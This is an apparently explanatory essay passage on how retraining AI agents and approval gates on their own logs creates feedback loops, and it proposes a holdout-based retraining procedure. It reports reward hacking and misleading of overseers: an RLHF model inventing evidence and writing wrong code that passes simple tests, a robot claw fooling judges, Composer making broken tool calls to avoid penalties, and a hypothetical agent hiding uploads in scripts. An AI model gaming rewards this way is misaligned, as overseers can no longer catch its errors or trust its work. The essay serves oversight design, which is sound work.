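A decision based on a prediction can also cause the predicted outcome. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) uses a scoring rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. Consumers whose inquiries fall just outside that window have an extra inquiry counted, although nothing else in their credit reports differs. The extra inquiry lowered their scores by five points on average.

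The lower score had no effect on defaults among people with clean records. Among people with earlier black marks, it raised defaults over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points. For this group, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling.

Whether retraining discourages such effects depends on how the scorer measures success. Suppose half of all borrowers have low scores and a 10% default rate, and the other half have high scores and a 2% rate. If having a low score then raises the first rate to 13.2%, the AUC rises from 0.68 to 0.70, because the scores now separate defaulters from other borrowers better. But the average squared error also rises, from 0.055 to 0.067, even if the scorer predicts both new rates exactly. Duarte and Fonseca conclude more generally that a scorer would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults if it aims for accurate forecasts,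 but not if it aims to separate defaulters from non-defaulters.

A gate might have a similar effect. If it blocks an upload to a company drive and the agent tries a riskier route, any resulting harm will make the project look dangerous and the block look justified. The credit study doesn't test this, but the possibility is a good reason to measure total harm per session as well as how well a gate ranks individual actions.

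### Agents that learn what reviewers approve

Training the agent itself on approvals also changes what it proposes. The agent may learn to propose harmful actions that reviewers wrongly approve, and to avoid harmless ones that they once denied.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early example from 2017, in which researchers trained a robot claw to grasp objects by asking people to judge its attempts. The people saw the claw from only one angle, and the claw learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

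Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found the same problem in text and code. They had people judge a language model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a model to score well with a reward model that imitates human judgements. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program.

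| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Rise in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

The answers were barely more correct than before. Nobody had trained the model to mislead, but it learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence when answering questions. On programming tasks, it also learned to write incorrect programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to use, and its code became harder to read.

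The models were small by current standards, and the training used stand-ins for the evaluators' decisions. The experiment therefore shows that optimising for something close to human approval can make mistakes harder to catch, but it did not involve agents asking permission to act.

An agent could adapt to an approval prompt in a similar way. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of harmful uploads when the prompt shows the address, but only 20% when a script hides it. Training on approvals would then favor moving uploads into scripts, even if the agent had no intention to deceive. If the agent moved all 1,500 uploads and the same share were harmful, reviewers would approve 180 harmful uploads instead of 45.

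#### Avoiding outcomes that count against it

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the training data.

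At first the team discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. If the team had not intervened, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

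In both cases, a missing outcome was better for the agent than a bad one, so training taught it to produce missing outcomes.

Penalising an agent for denials can teach it to avoid even harmless deletions, which changes the next log. If the agent stopped proposing deletions in shared storage, the overall denial rate would fall from 12% to 7.4%, which would look like progress. Composer avoided risky edits, so this behaviour is plausible, but its team did not test the effect of denials.

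A filter can hide an agent's proposals before any user sees them. According to Cursor, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had a filter in 2022 that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. The score depended partly on whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor guesses that the score was meant to predict acceptance. If so, retraining on the suggestions that users saw would not have corrected scores that were too low, because users could not accept suggestions they never saw. Cursor trained its own model to produce fewer bad suggestions instead of filtering them.

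#### Reviewers who change with experience

The reviewers' standards may shift as well. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The other reviews contained only comments.

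The reviewers also examined the code less closely, judging by their comments on specific lines, which fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' submissions weren't getting shorter, either.

The agents' code may have improved, but Yu and colleagues could not measure whether it had. They think the fall in comments makes habit a better explanation than justified trust, but a reviewer who finds fewer problems will also write fewer comments. Either way, an "approve" from a reviewer's hundredth review may not mean the same as one from the first. A company that retrains an agent on the latest approvals may therefore be training it to meet a lower standard each time.

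### A retraining procedure

To break these loops, a company needs some evidence that does not depend on the current gate's choices. *NOVA* (2026) proves a related result for AI systems retrained on their own accepted output. Something the system has yet to discover can vanish from what it produces, even if it started with a positive probability. Anchoring every round of training to the same base distribution prevents this. A random sample of actions can play a similar role for a gate:

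1. Before the gate decides, send a random 5% of proposals to a person who can't see its verdict. In the running example, this *holdout* would contain about 400 routine commands, 75 uploads and 25 deletions. For actions the person denies, use random approval or one of the substitutes described earlier. Without outcomes for these, the holdout has the same gap as the original log.
2. Inspect a random sample of the actions the gate approved, whether or not anyone has complained about them.
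3. Record the versions of the gate and the agent on every row, along with the gate's estimate, its threshold, the probability that the action would run, and whether a person or the gate decided. A date is not enough, since an agent retrained every five hours goes through more than 30 versions a week.
4. Train on observed outcomes, weighted by the recorded probabilities. Do not use one gate's denials as evidence of harm when training the next.
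5. Compare the old and new gates on holdout actions that neither has used. Afterwards, move those actions into the training data and collect new ones.
6. Track proposals, denials and inspected harm separately for each kind of action.

The holdout is useful because its cases are chosen at random and their outcomes are checked. The reviewers' answers should not be assumed correct, since reviewers may be as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

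The fifth step prevents a company from choosing gates that only look better. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examines systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves on the same data, and measures how far the results overstate real progress. Suppose a company tests ten equally good gates, and each result has a standard error of 4 percentage points, with errors independent across gates. The best result will, on average, overstate that gate's performance by about 6 points. If the company reuses the same holdout, it repeats this selection in every round.

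Inspection can reveal the upload problem even if complaints do not. Among 75 randomly chosen uploads, inspectors would find about 11 harmful ones, whereas ordinary reports would reveal about two. Finding 11 would show that the gate's 3% estimate is wrong, because at that rate fewer than one in 10,000 such samples would contain 11 or more. It would not prove that the rate of harmful uploads exceeds the 10% limit, because a true rate of exactly 10% would produce 11 or more in about one sample in eight.

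| Change in the log | Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The gate denies every action of one kind | It no longer gets outcomes that could correct it | Results of random approvals or a substitute |
| The agent stops proposing a kind of action | It has learned to avoid denials | Whether an earlier version proposes it on the same tasks |
| Reviewers approve more, but inspected harm does not fall | The agent has adapted to them, or they pay less attention | Catch rate on planted prompts |
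| Reported harm falls, but inspected harm does not | Fewer people notice harm | Share of inspected harms that someone had reported |

The company should decide what will halt retraining before it sees the results. It could stop and return the affected kind of action to human review if any of the following happens:

- Inspected harm is clearly higher than the gate's estimate.
- The new gate would start approving a kind of action with fewer than 29 inspected outcomes from a random sample. Even if all were harmless, a smaller sample could not show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 10%.
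- The catch rate on planted prompts falls by more than 10 percentage points.
- The denial rate for a kind of action changes by more than 20 points, or the agent stops proposing it, and nobody can explain why.

The last two thresholds are examples, and a company should set stricter ones for actions that it can't undo. After a halt, it should find out whether the gate or the agent changed before retraining on the same log, because that log may be the cause. To do this, it should run earlier versions of the gate on the same holdout actions and earlier versions of the agent on the same tasks in a sandbox. If neither changed, the reviewers or the work may have.
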